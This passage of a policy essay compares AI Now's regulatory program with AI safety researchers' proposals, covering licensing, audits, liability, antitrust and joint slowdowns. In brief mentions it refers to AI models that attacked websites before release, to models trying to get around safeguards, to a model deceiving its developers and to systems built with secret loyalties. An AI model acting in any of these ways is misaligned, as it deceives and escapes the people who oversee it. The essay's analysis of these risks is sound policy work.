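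The FDA's power also comes from a single requirement that companies get its approval before marketing a drug. AI has no such requirement, and it's hard to say which companies one would apply to. Walmart, for example, would be an AI company if the term covers every company that develops AI for its own use.

An AI agency might also end up serving the industry. By one estimate, company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency has to report to those companies on how it spends the money. An AI regulator might also need to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. AI Now concedes, too, that the FDA's requirements hinder competition between drug companies. An expensive approval process for AI could likewise protect the big companies AI Now wants to weaken.

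The models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States in summer 2026 had not yet gone on sale, as MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. A regulator that checked models only at release would have been too late to prevent the attacks.

This is a good objection to requiring approval only before sale, but a weaker one to the FDA model as a whole, because drug companies also need permission before they test a new drug on people. A similar rule for AI could require a company to show that its test environment is secure before it switches off a model's safeguards against hacking. AI Now's 2025 program covers development as well as use, so it could include such a rule.

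### What safety researchers have proposed

Some safety researchers had suggested going further than AI Now's experts in one respect, by licensing the models themselves. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which AI Now quotes in its FDA report, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, "and potentially to develop it as well". They compared this with the permits governments require for air travel, power generation and banking.

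Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme. AI Now wondered whether such a scheme would bring real scrutiny or "tip the scales in favor of incumbents". That depends largely on who sets the standard and whether the agency ever refuses an applicant. A license that every large company gets automatically would keep out small rivals without making the large companies any safer.

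The two programs are close on independent evaluation. On September 16, 2026, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards set by the government, and for compulsory independent audits of advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. Safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI signed it, as did Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, which work on consumer rights and democracy. The signatories also asked Congress to let states go beyond the federal rules, as Amba Kak had in 2025.

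ARI has also complained that no existing law requires a frontier developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The state laws mostly require a company to publish its plans and follow them. AI Now makes the same complaint when it says companies should have to prove their products are safe.

The two sides also agree that it should be easier for injured people to sue. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposed a model state law that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models. Under strict liability, a company pays for damage even if nobody can show it was careless. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is "locked inside" a few laboratories. AI Now had noted in 2024 how hard it is to prove that an AI system caused a particular harm. Strict liability would remove only part of the difficulty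 of suing, because victims would still have to show that the model caused the damage.

Strict liability also works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion can't pay for a trillion dollars in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that large. No one would be left to sue after human extinction. These limits are a reason to combine liability with checks before release, as the FDA system does.

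Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist at AI Now, explained its position on technical safety to *Politico* in September 2026. According to AI Now, he said relying on the industry to regulate itself and ensure alignment would "never be reliable enough to replace proper safety". The next month, he told the *New York Times* that AI companies were responsible for failing to use standard cybersecurity protocols.

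Many safety researchers would accept most of this. Redwood Research, for instance, designs safeguards meant to work even if alignment has failed and a model is trying to get around them. As with the Hugging Face break-in, the disagreement is over whether standard precautions will still be enough as models improve.

### Which systems, and which harms?

The proposals differ in what they cover. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) limits its federal plan to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", because ARI considers the main risks to be concentrated there. AI Now wants rules for foundation models and also for the employers, insurers and public agencies that use much simpler software. A small regulator could carry out ARI's plan, but AI Now's would require expertise in dozens of industries, which is one reason AI Now relies on bans and existing agencies.

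They also count different harms. AI Now includes low wages, high electricity bills and the loss of a say at work. Most frontier proposals concentrate on mass deaths and loss of control. But in another model bill, which would treat AI models as products, the Future of Life Institute mentions both a child's suicide and a terrorist's biological weapon.

AI Now's emphasis on whether a product works is of limited use in preventing catastrophe. It would keep the fraud detector off the market, but Claude Mythos Preview would do well on a test of whether it can find attacks. Many safety researchers worry about systems that work too well, so a regulator would also need tests for dangerous abilities, which AI Now's program covers in much less detail.

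AI Now and ARI also disagree about who should see the results. AI Now admires the FDA for making companies produce information that doctors, researchers and patients can use. ARI wants the government to have "confidential" access to information on how far companies have automated AI research. Secrecy is easier to defend when publication could help a rival or an attacker, but it leaves the public dependent on officials whom the industry may influence.

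AI Now differs most from safety researchers in wanting to limit AI companies as well as their products. Most safety proposals would let a company grow as large as it likes, as long as its models are safe. AI Now thinks that a sufficiently powerful company will eventually weaken whatever rules it has to follow. The lobbying against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act gives safety researchers a reason to take that argument seriously, even if they care only about catastrophe.

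### More competition or a joint slowdown?

Competition policy normally aims for more rivals, each trying to outdo the others. Such rivalry worries people who think AI companies are racing toward disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in which precautions slow a team down and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, as can hostility between them.

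The obvious remedy is for companies to agree to slow down together, but antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. In September 2026, AI companies' support for slowing development led to an antitrust suit. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

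Instead of granting a formal waiver, regulators could publish guidance explaining that companies may, for example, share information about a security flaw but not agree on release dates. This would help with much ordinary safety work but do little to enable a joint pause.

AI Now complained that officials and companies had worked out the White House commitments behind closed doors, and the same complaint would apply to privately negotiated slowdowns. The companies that are ahead could use a pause to protect their lead, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had paused for safety or for profit. But a ban on all coordination would hurt any company that wanted to be careful but would fall too far behind its competitors if it acted alone.

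Legislation could avoid much of this conflict. If a law required every developer to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves. American law also generally allows rivals to lobby together for legislation. AI Now would probably find a public law easier to accept than a private deal, though it would still want to know who wrote it. But an American law can't bind Chinese developers, so a worldwide slowdown would also need a treaty.

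The conflict is also smaller for AI Now's proposals than for competition policy in general. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have funded much of the race by investing in Anthropic and OpenAI. Barring cloud companies from such deals could leave less money for giant training runs, and a halt to new data centers would limit the computing power available for them. AI Now wants these measures for other reasons, but they might slow frontier AI more than some measures safety researchers have proposed. The rules it proposes against cloud companies favoring their own products would have the opposite effect, because they would make it easier for new developers to enter the race.

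### Attempts to join the two outlooks

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has tried to connect present harms directly to existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust gradually weaken the institutions that societies use to recover from shocks. Each harm makes the others worse, until a crisis that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

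If this is right, a regulator who stops AI from corrupting elections is also reducing existential risk, and AI Now has been working on the problem all along. But the account needs evidence that the harms reinforce one another faster than societies can repair the damage. Societies have recovered from wars and depressions, and a long decline isn't existential unless it becomes permanent. AI Now might object instead that a disabled person who wrongly loses home care has suffered a serious harm whether or not it contributes to the end of civilization, and that regulators shouldn't need that connection to act.

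Some safety researchers have approached AI Now's concerns by studying how people could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, observes that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced those people might obey a single leader. A developer could also build secret loyalties into its systems, or keep the most powerful ones for itself. The paper recommends auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent parties access to the most advanced capabilities.

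This comes close to AI Now's fear of concentrated power, and it doesn't require machines to have goals of their own. Still, Davidson and colleagues mainly want to prevent an illegitimate seizure of power in the future, while AI Now objects to power that companies already hold legally. The recommendation to share access also adds risk, because every additional party with a dangerous model could misuse or lose it.

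Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a less ambitious approach in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons without resolving their disagreement. One senator might vote for independent audits to catch discrimination, and another to catch a model that deceives its developers.

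Something like this has begun to happen. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has been endorsed by the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a group of Christian leaders, the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. Evan Greer, who directs Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has long campaigned against AI surveillance, took a similar position in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). She said people can't trust the industry to regulate itself but should believe its leaders when they say the technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation to address the harm companies had already done and prevent future harm.

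Such agreements are weak because legislators eventually have to fill in the details. People who all want "independent audits" may disagree about whether to audit a frontier developer or a welfare office first, and an agency with 50 auditors can't do both thoroughly. They may also split if a company offers one side most of what it wants, such as strict frontier rules, in exchange for overriding state laws on hiring and healthcare. The September letter's signatories guarded against part of that bargain by insisting that states keep the right to go further.
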